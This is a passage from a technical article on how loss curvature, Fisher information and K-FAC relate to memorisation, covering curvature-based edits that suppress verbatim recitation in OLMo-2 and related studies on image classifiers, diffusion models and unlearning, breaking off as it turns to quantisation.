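The Hessian H, which describes the curvature of the loss, is far too large to compute. A weight matrix with 4,096 inputs and 11,008 outputs, a typical size in a 7-billion-parameter model, has about 45 million weights, so the Hessian for that matrix alone has about 2 × 10¹⁵ entries.

The loss is curved because it is a curved function of the model's raw token scores, and because those scores are curved functions of the weights. The Gauss-Newton approximation keeps the curvature from the first source and drops the curvature from the second. *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) explains that the dropped part is negligible when the model predicts its training data almost perfectly.

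For the loss used to train language models, the Gauss-Newton matrix equals the Fisher information F, which has a more direct meaning. Dangel, Mucsányi and colleagues (2025), in *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, derive it from the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a small change δ to the weights,

KL(old predictions, new predictions) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

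Fisher information therefore measures how far a change moves the model's predictions, whether or not it makes them worse. There is no slope term, because the divergence is zero when nothing has changed and can only rise from there. F can also be written as an average over many positions in a text:

F = average of s sᵀ

Here s is the gradient of the log-probability of a token that the model itself samples at that position, so this requires no labelled data.

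### K-FAC and the pieces of a weight matrix

F is as large as the Hessian. K-FAC, which James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced in 2015, makes it manageable by treating each weight matrix separately and splitting its share of F into two smaller tables. For each token, it needs only the activation a that enters the matrix and the gradient g on the output side, which gives the effect of each output on the log-probability of the sampled token. The gradient for the weight from input j to output i is then gᵢaⱼ. K-FAC collects

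A = average of a aᵀ, G = average of g gᵀ

and approximates

F ≈ G ⊗ A

The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of G multiplies every entry of A. For the matrix above, A has about 17 million entries and G about 121 million, few enough for a computer to store and analyse.

The eigenvectors vⱼ of A are directions in the input, and each eigenvalue μⱼ is the average squared size of the activations along vⱼ. The eigenvectors uᵢ of G are directions in the output, and each eigenvalue λᵢ measures how strongly predictions depend on uᵢ. Each pair of eigenvectors defines one piece of the weight matrix, uᵢvⱼᵀ, which adds uᵢ to the output in proportion to how much of vⱼ the input contains. The estimated curvature of this piece is λᵢμⱼ, so it is sharp if its input direction is common and its output direction matters to the predictions, and flat otherwise.

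### Sharp alone, flat on average

If a model uses certain weights only to recite one passage, disturbing those weights should ruin the passage without affecting other text. The loss on that passage would curve sharply in the direction of the disturbance, but the loss averaged over all texts would look flat in the same direction. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a plain-language account of the research, presents this reversal as the central idea.

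For example, suppose 1,000 examples each have a private direction with a curvature of 100, and all of them share one direction with a curvature of 1. In the average, each private direction has a curvature of 100/1,000 = 0.1, while the shared direction still has 1. The order has reversed. A step of 0.1 along each kind of direction has these effects:

| Step of 0.1 along | Loss on an example that uses the direction | Average loss over 1,000 examples |
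|---|---|---|
| one private direction | ½ × 100 × 0.01 = +0.5 | +0.0005 |
| the shared direction | ½ × 1 × 0.01 = +0.005 | +0.005 |

*Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues, 2026) gives the same factor in general form. Averaging over a dataset of |D| samples scales the Fisher information along a direction specific to one sample by about 1/|D|. Fisher information is never negative along any direction, so averaging dilutes these directions rather than cancelling them, although the Goodfire paper describes them as largely cancelling out.

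Dilution also has a limit. A step of 0.1 along all 1,000 private directions at once raises the loss by 0.5 on every example, and so by 0.5 on average. Because the loss is flat along private directions, changing a few of them raises the average loss only slightly, but changing all of them has little effect only on text that doesn't depend on any.

### What the reversal takes for granted

The evidence that individual memorised examples have high loss curvature comes from earlier work. Two of the studies that the Goodfire researchers cite, including *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, measured curvature with respect to the input, not the weights. The researchers note this but consider the distinction unimportant for their argument. It matters for a claim about weights, because a model could be sensitive to one changed word in a passage without being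 sensitive to a small change in its weights.

The loss on a confidently recited passage may be flat even when measured on that passage alone, because the loss flattens as the model approaches certainty. If a private direction has a curvature of 100 when the model gives a token a probability of 0.5, its curvature is only 0.4 at a probability of 0.999, provided the token scores depend on the weights in the same way. Memorised text would then rely on flat directions partly because the model is so certain of it and partly because few other texts use those directions. Both explanations imply the same ranking when curvature is averaged over data, so the OLMo-2 results below cannot distinguish between them.

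K-FAC exaggerates the reversal because it multiplies the average squared activation by the average squared gradient, whereas the exact calculation averages their product. The two methods agree only if activations and gradients vary independently. Suppose one example in 1,000 has a curvature of 100, from a squared activation of 10 and a squared gradient of 10, and both are zero on the other 999. The exact average is 100/1,000 = 0.1. K-FAC averages the activation and the gradient to 0.01 each, which gives a product of 0.0001. It also gives 0.0001 to every pair that combines one example's activation with another's gradient, although the two never occur together in any example.

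Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues found that these products of eigenvalues were usually the largest source of error in K-FAC in small networks trained on images of digits. A corrected version, EK-FAC, keeps the same pairs but measures the curvature along each one directly, which takes one extra pass over the data (*Under the Influence*, 2026). Bernstein and colleagues also find the reversal with exact Fisher information in image classifiers, so it does not depend on K-FAC.

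### How memorised text uses the spectrum in OLMo-2

The Goodfire researchers studied OLMo-2, a family of models with public training data. They collected A and G from about 20 million tokens of its training mixtures, a tiny part of the trillions it was trained on. A passage with five copies in the corpus would almost certainly not be in the sample, so it would add no curvature to any direction that only that passage uses.

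They concentrated on the MLP layers, each of which has three weight matrices in OLMo-2. The gate and up matrices read from the residual stream, and the down matrix writes the result back. For memorised text, they used passages from the pretraining corpus Dolma that the model continued exactly for 48 tokens when given 64 tokens of context. One part of the paper swaps the two lengths, but the methods section and the appendix both give 64 for the context and 48 for the continuation.

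They then compared how strongly memorised and other ("clean") text activated different parts of the curvature spectrum:

activation ratio = |Cx_mem| / |Cx_clean|

where C is a piece of the weight matrix and x_mem and x_clean are activations from memorised and clean text. At the input to the MLP in layer 22 of the 7-billion-parameter model, the flattest 50% of eigenvectors responded 23.1% more strongly to memorised text. The sharpest 10% responded 26% more strongly to clean text. The bands in between fell in the expected order.

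This measurement used only the activation side of K-FAC. The eigenvectors of A with the largest eigenvalues are the most common directions in the model's activations, so the ratios show that memorised passages use common directions less than clean text does. Unusual text might do the same without being memorised, and the samples printed in the paper include lists of numbers, fragments of web code and a page about Spanish verbs. As with the probes for memorised passages, a control group with the same kinds of content would help separate memorisation from odd formatting.

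### The edit, step by step

The ratios show a correlation. To test whether the model needs the flat directions for recitation, the researchers removed them from the weights. For each weight matrix W, the edit has four steps:

1. **Rotate.** Rewrite W in terms of the eigenvector pairs, as C = U_Gᵀ W U_A. The columns of U_G and U_A are the eigenvectors of G and A, and the entry Cᵢⱼ says how much of the piece uᵢvⱼᵀ the matrix contains.
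2. **Rank.** Order the pairs by their estimated curvature, λᵢμⱼ.
3. **Cut.** Keep pairs from the top until they hold a chosen share of the total curvature, and set every other entry of C to zero.
4. **Rotate back.** Multiply by U_G on the left and U_Aᵀ on the right to get the new weight matrix.

If a matrix has two inputs and two outputs, with λ = (3, 1) and μ = (2, 1), its total curvature is 12, so keeping 60% means keeping at least 7.2. The sharpest pair has a curvature of 6, so the edit also keeps the next sharpest.

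| Pair | Curvature λᵢμⱼ | Amount in W, Cᵢⱼ | Edit | Estimated effect of removal, ½λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₁, v₁ | 6 | 0.5 | kept | 0.75 |
| u₁, v₂ | 3 | 0.2 | kept | 0.06 |
| u₂, v₁ | 2 | 4 | removed | 16 |
| u₂, v₂ | 1 | 1 | removed | 0.5 |

The last column gives the KL divergence from removing each piece, calculated with the formula. In this example, the edit removes the piece with by far the largest effect, because the ranking doesn't account for how much of each piece the matrix contains. *K-FAC Memorization Suppression*, a project on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, proposes to rank by λᵢμⱼCᵢⱼ² instead and to compare both rankings on the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2. So far it lists only predicted results.

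The effect of an edit also depends on how much curvature it keeps. In the illustration with 1,000 examples, the private directions together hold 100 of the 101 units of exact curvature, so an edit that kept 60% of the curvature would retain about 596 of the private directions. The reversal predicts the order in which an edit removes directions, but not how much recitation will survive.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers edited only the gate and up matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25, keeping 60% of the curvature in each.

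### What the edited model still recites

They tested the edit on Dolma passages and on 512 historical quotations, where the model had to produce the last eight tokens. They did not use the quotations to choose the settings. The table also includes two other edits, BalancedSubnet (BSN) and singular value decomposition (SVD). BSN is an earlier method that learns which individual weights to switch off, using examples of the text to be forgotten. SVD splits a matrix into pieces ordered by size, without using any data. Perplexity is measured on ordinary text.

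| Model and edit | Dolma passages recited exactly | Quotations recited exactly | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, no edit | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| 7B, K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| 7B, SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |
| 7B, BSN | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| 1B, no edit | 98.5% | 98.5% | 23.19 |
| 1B, K-FAC | 2.8% | 27.7% | 26.53 |
| 1B, SVD | 3.2% | 39.6% | 26.94 |
| 1B, BSN | 3.0% | 57.0% | 25.41 |

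The quotations are the best evidence for the K-FAC edit. BSN mostly removed the kind of passages it had trained on, whereas the K-FAC edit also suppressed most of the quotations, which came from a different source. This suggests that different kinds of memorised text depend on the same part of the spectrum.

The edited model often writes something close to the original text. For example, the unedited model continues a Bible verse with "the wedding was furnished with guests", while the edited one describes a wedding hall "filled with guests". The edited model can still reproduce some very well-known text exactly. Among a set of common prompts, the 7-billion-parameter version correctly continues the preamble to the US Constitution and completes "The quick brown fox jumps", but it gets the opening of *Harry Potter* slightly wrong and puts Privet Drive in London. These few examples fit the view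 that heavily repeated passages are harder to remove, but the researchers did not sort their results by number of copies.

The edit also leaves some memorisation in place. When the researchers shifted the position of the prompts, the edited model reproduced an average of 13.3 tokens verbatim, up from 6.6. They don't claim to have removed the memories completely, and they expect some would return after further training.

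### Does the result depend on curvature?

At 7 billion parameters, the SVD edit does about as well as the K-FAC edit. They differ by only about seven of the 512 quotations, too few to mean much, and SVD has slightly better perplexity. The researchers suggest that the largest pieces of the weight matrix may happen to line up with the sharpest directions, but they did not test this directly. If so, the SVD edit roughly approximates the K-FAC edit. Otherwise, there is more than one way to suppress recitation by simplifying MLP layers, and curvature has no special role. K-FAC has a clearer advantage at 1 billion parameters, where the model still recites 27.7% of the quotations after the K-FAC edit, compared with 39.6% after the SVD edit. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) also reduces verbatim recall by removing attention heads, without ranking anything by curvature.

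The K-FAC edit finds its directions without examples of memorised text, but the researchers used such examples to choose the layers and threshold. They tried combinations of up to three layers and thresholds from 60% to 90%, using half of their 1,000 memorised Dolma passages to see which settings worked. Goodfire says that later versions might not need these examples. So far, the results show that flat directions matter for recitation in layers 23 to 25, but not whether they do throughout the model.

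The edit is also too large to treat as a small perturbation. The removed pairs are the flattest, so at least 40% of all pairs, and probably far more, are needed to make up 40% of the curvature. The SVD edit removes half of the pieces of one gate matrix. Curvature can suggest which pieces to remove but cannot predict the result of removing so many at once. An experiment on stability would remove the flat pieces gradually and record the loss on memorised and ordinary text at each stage.

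### How much of the difference is due to length

The edit also did considerable damage to ordinary prediction. Perplexity rose from 19.0 to 22.8, which means that ordinary text lost about 0.18 nats of log-probability per token. This makes a typical 48-token passage about 6,000 times less probable. The rise in perplexity cannot be compared directly with the fall from 99.9% to 3.4%, because the two measures are on different scales.

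Small errors also compound in exact recitation. If each next token had a 93.2% chance of being right, given a correct continuation up to that point, the chance of getting all 48 right would be 3.4%. With the same chance per token, a three-token answer to a factual question would be right 81% of the time. The edited model kept close to this share of its original score on facts. Real passages vary, so 93.2% is not an estimate of the actual damage, but the same level of damage per token could produce both a collapse in recitation and a modest loss of facts.

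By the same calculation, the drop per token was larger for the quotations than for the Dolma passages, because 16.1% over eight tokens corresponds to about 80% per token. It would be fairer to compare the loss per token on memorised passages with the loss per token on similar passages the model has not memorised.

### From logic to arithmetic

The Goodfire researchers next tested the edited model on tasks that depend on memory to different degrees. Its accuracy was 95–106% of the unedited model's on logical reasoning, 93–99% on questions that came with a source text, 74–86% on questions it had to answer from memory, and 66–74% on mathematics. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on some of these tasks.

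| Task | No edit | K-FAC | BSN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 75.6 |
| TriviaQA with a source text | 76.0 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
| TriviaQA from memory | 78.0 | 64.8 | 76.6 |
| PopQA (facts from memory) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 77.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 61.0 |
| Counting objects | 62.4 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 27.2 |

Answer length does not fully explain this pattern. TriviaQA answers are equally short with and without a source text, but the model lost 13.2 points without one and 4.0 points with one. The K-FAC edit therefore damages recall of facts more than it damages reading. The apparent gains in logic are less certain. The improvement on Boolean expressions was about 12 answers out of 250, and accuracy on a harder task, ordering seven objects, fell from 32.8% to 30.4%.

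The edit harms arithmetic even more than factual recall. In one GSM8K problem, the edited model correctly works out that three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but gives the total as 220 instead of 260. The rest of its working matches the unedited model's. On multi-step arithmetic, the edited model keeps only 40% of its original accuracy, well below the range reported for mathematics.

The activation ratios match this pattern. In the edited layers, memorised text activates the flat end of the spectrum about 1.6 times as strongly as questions from OpenBookQA do, and the edit barely affects performance on that test. Simple sums activate the flat end about as strongly as memorised text does. The model may have memorised many sums, as people memorise multiplication tables, or it could equally be calculating them with a precise method that ordinary text seldom requires. The researchers leave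 both possibilities open, but in either case the flat directions hold more than verbatim passages.

BSN makes the pattern harder to interpret. It suppressed nearly as many Dolma passages as K-FAC but lowered scores by only 2.8 points on PopQA and 2.0 points on multi-step arithmetic. A model can therefore stop reproducing particular passages and still keep most of its facts. But BSN left 60% of the quotations intact, and the edited model's output often degenerated into repetitions of the word "measure". None of these edits suppressed memorised text broadly while sparing facts and arithmetic, and the experiments do not show whether any edit could.

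### Rare facts

If a direction is flat because few texts use it, the edit should damage recall of rare facts more than common ones. The researchers tested this on factual relations collected by Hernandez and colleagues. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country's largest city, changed by a few points at most. Accuracy on company CEOs, one of the rarest relations, fell by 78% relative to the unedited model.

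The order of the relations comes from the training data of an earlier OLMo model and reflects how often a relation forms a linear structure, which is only a rough proxy for its frequency. Relations also differ in other ways, since a CEO's name is often longer than a city's and a company's CEO changes over time. A stronger test would compare common and rare facts within one relation, such as the capitals of large and small countries. Still, the result is consistent with the idea that repetition makes a fact durable.

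### New skills in flat directions

If flat directions are those the model hardly uses on general text, they should be able to store new skills as well as memorised text. *CrispEdit* (2026) relies on this idea. It uses K-FAC in the opposite way from the OLMo-2 edit, leaving the sharp pairs unchanged and writing new information into the flat ones.

Xiao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *CurvDelta*, apply the same idea to further training. They estimate A and G from text that represents the abilities they want to preserve, and find the leading eigenvectors that hold a chosen share of each table's total. They then remove those directions from every update:

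ΔW = P_out δ P_in

Here δ is the proposed training update, and P_out and P_in are matrices that remove its components along the leading eigenvectors of G and A. The model can therefore change only along pairs of eigenvectors, one from G and one from A, that both have small eigenvalues.

They trained Llama-2-7B on 100,000 mathematics examples in this way, and it scored 58.4% on GSM8K, compared with 59.3% after ordinary training. Its average score on three tests of general knowledge fell from 45.6 to 41.8, whereas ordinary training reduced it to 31.7. Training on code gave a similar result. The model scored 39.6% on a programming test, compared with 37.2% after ordinary training. Flat directions can hold skills that generalise to new problems, so flatness alone is a poor sign of memorisation.

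Restricting training to flat directions can also remove memorised text. Xiao and colleagues used this restriction to train a Llama-2-7B model to forget a set of books it had memorised. Its score for verbatim recall, which measures overlap with the original text, fell from 99.7 to 11.6, compared with 14.2 for a model that had never trained on the books. But its score for knowledge it was supposed to keep also fell, from 69.1 to 55.8, while the model that had never trained on the books scored 68.6. The experiment doesn't prove that flat directions originally held the books, because an update can override a memory without changing the weights that store it, as Hase and colleagues found for facts.

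A further experiment by Xiao and colleagues shows that the choice of flat directions matters. They trained Llama-3.2-3B to forget facts about invented authors, using flat directions or equally large sets of sharp or random ones. Training along flat directions produced the strongest forgetting and preserved the model's other abilities, which the sharp and random sets harmed at the highest learning rate.

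Flatness also depends on the text used to measure it. A direction that carries a new mathematical skill may be flat on web pages and sharp on mathematics problems. OLMo-2 might therefore keep its arithmetic ability if the researchers collected their 20 million tokens from text with far more arithmetic. If it did and recitation still collapsed, that would be good evidence that the model holds arithmetic and recitation in separate directions.

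## The curvature account tested on image models and small transformers

It is hard to prove that a language model memorised a passage, because it might have predicted the passage without memorising it. With an image classifier, researchers can plant training examples that no rule could predict. Bernstein and colleagues did this in 2026, using networks small enough that they could compute each layer's exact Fisher information instead of approximating it with K-FAC.

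### Planted images

They started with CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships. They added 500 images of random noise, each with the colour statistics of a randomly chosen class and a label chosen independently at random. The labels can't be predicted from the noise, so a network can only memorise them. They trained ResNet-20, a convolutional network with 20 layers, until it classified every training image correctly, including the noise images.

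The edit resembles the one for OLMo-2. Working on one layer at a time, Bernstein and colleagues found the eigenvectors of the Fisher information and kept only the part of the weights that lies along the k sharpest ones. In the first layer, keeping about 45 directions was enough to hold accuracy near its maximum on both training and test photographs from CIFAR-10, but the network correctly classified under 30% of the planted images. Guessing would give 10%, so the edit removed most but not all of the memorised labels.

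In the last layer, accuracy on photographs and planted images rose together as k increased, so no value of k separated them. This layer only turns the features computed by earlier layers into a class. If those layers have already given a planted image the features of a cat, the last layer can classify it like any other cat image. The same perturbation can therefore affect mainly memorised items in one layer and all items alike in another.

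### Wrong labels

Unlike a noise image, a mislabelled photograph has a correct class, so an edit that removes the wrong label might reveal the right one. Bernstein and colleagues trained another ResNet-20 after replacing 10% of the training labels with wrong ones. Keeping only the sharpest directions of the first layer reduced but did not eliminate recall of the wrong labels. The edited network also predicted the true labels of those photographs at a rate well above chance.

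Deeper in the network, the result depended on which photographs the researchers used to compute the Fisher information. In the third-to-last layer, the edit separated right from wrong labels when they used only correctly labelled photographs, but less well when they included the mislabelled ones. Editing all layers together separated the labels only when they left out the mislabelled photographs. This makes the method less useful, because someone who can leave out the mislabelled photographs already knows which they are.

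The OLMo-2 edit may have avoided this problem by accident, because its sample of training text was too small to include most rarely repeated passages, though it probably included common licences.

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* includes a larger test, in which the Goodfire researchers trained a vision transformer with 86 million parameters on ImageNet and gave 10% of the images random labels. They then edited the first and last MLP layers, keeping 75% of the curvature as estimated by K-FAC.

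| Edit | Wrong labels reproduced | True labels given for the same images | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 10.5% | 67.0% |
| SVD | 3.5% | 58.9% | 67.8% |
| K-FAC | 3.5% | 66.5% | 71.7% |

Ranking by curvature did better here than SVD, although the two had been about equal in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2. The edit also improved predictions on new images, but it made OLMo-2 worse at predicting ordinary text. Removing memorised wrong labels helps because they contradict the rule the network is meant to learn, whereas a memorised quotation or fact usually contradicts nothing, so removing it brings no such benefit.

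### Which images shape which directions

The Fisher information of a dataset is the average of one matrix Fᵢ per image. Image i therefore contributes cᵢ = uᵀFᵢu to the curvature along a direction u of length 1. To find out whether a direction matters to many images or few, Bernstein and colleagues computed its participation ratio:

Ψ = (Σᵢ cᵢ)² / (n Σᵢ cᵢ²)

where n is the number of images. If 1,000 images contribute equally, the ratio is 1. If ten contribute equally and the others nothing, it is 10² / (1,000 × 10) = 0.01, and if only one contributes, it is 0.001.

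In the first layer of the network with planted images, the ratio fell about tenfold from the sharpest directions to the flattest. Photographs contributed most to the sharp directions and planted images to the flat ones, as the curvature account predicts. In the network with wrong labels, mislabelled and correctly labelled photographs contributed in the same proportion throughout the spectrum.

This difference makes sense because a mislabelled cat has the same edges and colours as any other cat, so it depends on the same first-layer weights. The label also doesn't enter the Fisher information directly, since the calculation uses the network's own predictions. Yet removing the flat directions of this layer still harmed recall of the wrong labels more than ordinary accuracy. A participation ratio measures how many images are sensitive to a direction, but the network can use that direction for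 different purposes in two equally sensitive images.

When participation is measured may matter too. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) followed a ResNet-18 during training on CIFAR-10 with half the labels wrong. As the network began to fit the wrong labels, its gradients spread over more directions, and the difference in spread between wrongly and correctly labelled examples grew. The spread shrank again after the network had memorised the labels. Bernstein and colleagues measured participation after training, when such a difference might have faded.

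They also removed the sharpest directions of single images. This did less damage to photographs than to planted images, and mislabelled photographs reverted to their true label more often than they kept the wrong one. Removing nine directions belonging to one planted image reduced average accuracy on the whole planted set from 100% to 75.6%, but accuracy on test photographs only from 84.3% to 83.4%. The planted images must therefore share some directions. These directions can still be flat on average, because only 1% of the training images use them. The same removal for one mislabelled photograph left recall of the wrong labels across all mislabelled photographs at 99.8%, which is closer to each memorised example having its own private direction.

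### A transformer that memorises tasks

Bernstein and colleagues also tried the edit on a transformer with three blocks, each containing an attention layer and an MLP layer. Every training sequence contained 20 pairs of x and y, where x is a list of five numbers and y = w·x. The hidden list w stays the same within a sequence, so the model can infer it from the earlier pairs and use it to predict the last y. In training, w came from a fixed set.

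When the model was trained on a small set of task vectors w, it first learned to handle any w, then got worse at new ones as it specialised in those from training. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) attributes this kind of change to a shifting trade-off between loss and complexity, in which training comes to favour a more complex solution that fits the training tasks better.

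Keeping only the sharpest directions of the MLP layer in the second block partly reversed this specialisation. The edited model did worse on the memorised tasks and better on new ones, closing about half the gap to its best performance earlier in training. The same edit to any other layer, including the attention layer in that block, made the model worse on both kinds of task. The general method was still present in the weights, but the memorised tasks had been interfering with it.

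This is closer to factual than to verbatim memorisation, because the training data never included w itself and each w appeared only through many different sequences. The result also depends on choosing the right layer, which the researchers found by testing all of them.

### The barcode model

Why would deleting weights improve predictions? Bernstein and colleagues answer with a linear model that they can solve exactly. Each example has r useful features, which determine its labels, and d random numbers, which identify it like a barcode. In the simplest case, there is one useful feature and one label y, which is +1 or −1. If training flips the label with probability ρ, the label the model sees is

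ỹ = (1 − 2ρ)y + ξ

The noise ξ averages zero and has a variance of 4ρ(1 − ρ), or 0.36 if 10% of the labels are wrong.

The model fits the useful features and the barcodes together, by least squares. With unlimited data, it would give the barcodes no weight, because they have nothing to do with which labels flipped. In a finite dataset, some barcode numbers happen to line up with the flips, so the model gives them a list of weights θ that improves its fit to the training labels. A new example has a new barcode z, and the extra term θ·z in the prediction is pure noise. It adds |θ|² to the average squared error. Averaging this over possible training sets gives the error that one can remove by deleting the barcode weights after training:

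ΔR = Tr(Σ) · d / (n − r − d − 1)

Here n is the number of training examples, and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of the label noise, 0.36 in the simple case. With d = 100 barcode numbers and r = 1, the effect depends strongly on n:

| Training examples n | n − r − d − 1 | Error removed, ΔR | Threshold, 1 + √(d/(n − r)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,102 | 1,000 | 0.036 | 1.30 |
| 202 | 100 | 0.36 | 1.71 |
| 112 | 10 | 3.6 | 1.95 |

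With 112 examples, the barcodes alone raise the fitted model's error above 1, the error of a model that always answers 0.

The formula assumes that we know which weights belong to the barcodes, but the Fisher edit has to find them by their curvature, which in this linear model is the variance of the features along each direction. Every barcode number has a variance of 1, but chance correlations make some combinations look larger. A useful feature stands out only if its variance exceeds the threshold in the last column. Below that, it mixes with the barcodes, and removing the flat directions removes part of it too. A useful feature with a variance of 1.5 would stand out with 1,102 examples but not with 202. Keeping every direction is best if few labels are wrong, because this loss then outweighs the gain, but removing some is best if many are wrong. The damage to arithmetic and rare facts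 in OLMo-2 might also come from losing useful features that are used too rarely to stand out.

The formula applies only when n − r is greater than d + 1. In that case, a linear model has fewer weights than examples and cannot fit every wrong label, whereas the ResNet-20 fitted them all. The barcode model therefore explains how partly memorised noise harms predictions, but it does not describe complete recall.

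### Sharp in the input or in the weights?

The curvature account assumes that the loss on each memorised example is sharp. The Goodfire researchers cite studies to support this assumption, but two of those studies measured curvature with respect to the input, not the weights.

In *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples*, Garg, Ravikumar and Roy deliberately mislabelled 1–10% of the images in three datasets and trained networks until they had memorised them. A randomly chosen mislabelled image had higher curvature than a randomly chosen one with its original label between 84% and 100% of the time, depending on the dataset and the share of wrong labels. Without weight decay, 45 of the 100 ImageNet images with the highest curvature belonged to pairs of duplicates with conflicting labels. However, the researchers averaged curvature over all of training, so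 a high score may reflect the period when the network was still learning an image. It doesn't show that the loss remains sharp once the network has memorised the image.

The other is by Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Privacy, Memorization, and Input Curvature Links*. For counterfactual memorisation (here, the gain in accuracy on x from training on it), they prove that

memorisation of x ≤ (input curvature at x) / L + c

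where L is the largest possible loss and c is the same for every example. The curvature in this bound comes from networks trained without x, so it describes an example that the network has not memorised. The constant can also be very large. One part of it is (4m − 1)γ/L, where m is the number of training examples and γ limits the gap between training and test loss. With 50,000 images and γ/L = 0.001, this part alone is about 200, while the memorisation score cannot exceed 1. The better evidence is from their experiments on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where memorisation did rise roughly in line with input curvature.

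The curvature of the loss with respect to the input is related to its curvature with respect to the weights, but the two can differ. Suppose a network multiplies an input x by one weight w and the loss is f(wx). The curvature is w²f″ with respect to the input and x²f″ with respect to the weight. Both grow with f″, but if f″ and x stay the same, tripling w multiplies the input curvature by nine and leaves the weight curvature unchanged. Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, prove a more general link for networks that begin by multiplying the input by a weight matrix. They bound the slope of the loss with respect to the input in terms of its slope with respect to those first weights, plus a term proportional to the loss. Because this result covers only slopes and the first layer, it cannot justify a curvature-based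 edit to layers 23 to 25 of a language model.

### Evidence from the weights

Bernstein and colleagues' experiment is more relevant because it changed the weights by removing single-image directions. Planted images depended on their own sharpest directions more than photographs did. This fits the premise, although the experiment measured the damage from removing those directions, not their sharpness.

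In *Membership Privacy Risks of Sharpness Aware Minimization*, Kim, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) found that training for flatness increased memorisation, although a reduction might be expected. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for the small change to the weights that would raise the loss most, and trains the network to keep the loss low after that change. On CIFAR-100, networks trained with SAM classified new images slightly better than ordinarily trained networks (69.1% v. 67.7%). They also memorised more, especially unusual but correctly labelled images, such as tigers in water. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the stronger of two attacks recognised 31.0% of the training images for SAM, compared with 27.0% for ordinary training.

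By contrast, *Catastrophic Fisher Explosion* (2020) reports that networks memorise fewer wrong labels when training penalises the trace of the Fisher information, which is the sum of the curvature over all directions.

The two results may be compatible. Private directions are flat on average, but there are so many that together they can account for most of the curvature, as in the earlier illustration with 1,000 examples. A penalty on the summed curvature would therefore strongly affect memorised examples. SAM responds mainly to the sharpest direction of the average loss, which in that illustration is the shared one, so it barely affects the private directions. Neither study tested this explanation. They also examined different kinds of examples, as one used unusual images, such as an atypical tiger, and the other used wrong labels.

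### Diffusion models

A diffusion model generates images by starting from noise and gradually removing it. Sule and colleagues trained such models on small sets of ImageNet photographs and celebrity faces and measured input curvature during training. At intervals they generated 10,000 images and counted an image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. A model trained on 128 photographs produced no copies after 2,000 training steps, but after 150,000 steps 99.8% of its images were copies. A model trained on 4,096 photographs never produced more than a few copies.

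Average curvature on the training images rose with the share of copies, but it began to rise before any copying, so the rise alone does not show when memorisation begins. For the faces, a better sign was when curvature on unseen images began to differ from curvature on training images. For the photographs, the relative gap between the two peaked only when most of the models were already copying, which would be late for a warning.

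Curvature was much less informative about single images. In a model that reproduced all its training images, an image's curvature did not predict how often the model copied it. As a group, copied images generally had higher curvature than uncopied ones. When Sule and colleagues removed the ten most-copied images and retrained, the new model's curvature at those images roughly tracked the effect of leaving them out, until the model became heavily overfitted. They also prove a bound similar to that of Ravikumar and colleagues, but describe their own as a plausibility argument. Input curvature can help detect that a model is memorising, but it poorly predicts which items the model has memorised most strongly.

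### Coherence and forgetting

If memorised examples do have private sharp directions, they should be easier to dislodge than general knowledge. Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, develop this idea for a network that is trained to forget some examples and keep others. Each step raises the loss on the first group and lowers it on the second. The outcome depends on coherence, a measure of how far examples share their sharp directions. For a single set of examples with Hessians Hᵢ, it is

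σ = (largest eigenvalue of S) / (largest eigenvalue of any Hᵢ), with Sᵢⱼ = ‖Hᵢ^½ Hⱼ^½‖

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If 50 examples are all sharp along the same direction and equally so, σ is 50. If each has its own direction at right angles to the others, σ is 1. For unlearning, Chang and Khanna apply the same measure to pairs made up of one example to keep and one to forget. They prove that the more coherent the pairs are, the more curvature it takes for random differences between training batches to drive the weights away from the old solution. Low coherence therefore makes forgetting easier.

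The step from coherence to memorisation is weaker. The paper analyses a two-layer network whose inputs mix a shared signal with random noise, and argues that coherence is lower when the network has to memorise the noise. But it compares upper bounds rather than coherence itself, and the resulting ratio differs by at most a factor of two between pure noise and pure signal.

Chang and Khanna also trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with different amounts of added noise, and then made each network forget a tenth of its training images. After 450 steps, the loss on those images was 2.5, 2.9 and 5.6 for noise variances of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The runs varied too much to distinguish the first two figures. The paper does not report accuracy on the images the network was meant to keep, so part of the increase could be general damage. Their theory does not account for such damage either,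 because it counts unlearning as successful when the weights leave the old solution.

Chang and Khanna do not extend the account to verbatim memorisation in language models, which they say may involve other mechanisms. If it did apply there, the MIT licence should be much harder to dislodge than a passage that appeared once, because thousands of copies of the licence would have nearly identical Hessians and so be highly coherent.

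## Rounding and pruning the weights

People who run a language model on limited hardware usually quantise it first, storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits in memory. Quantisation is therefore the most common way that the weights behind memorised text are perturbed. Unlike curvature-based edits, the simplest form of quantisation ignores what each weight does. If memorised passages depend on finer adjustments to the weights than general ability does, rounding should damage them first.

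### What rounding does to a weight

The simplest method, round-to-nearest, splits the weights into blocks and rounds each weight to a multiple of a step Δ:

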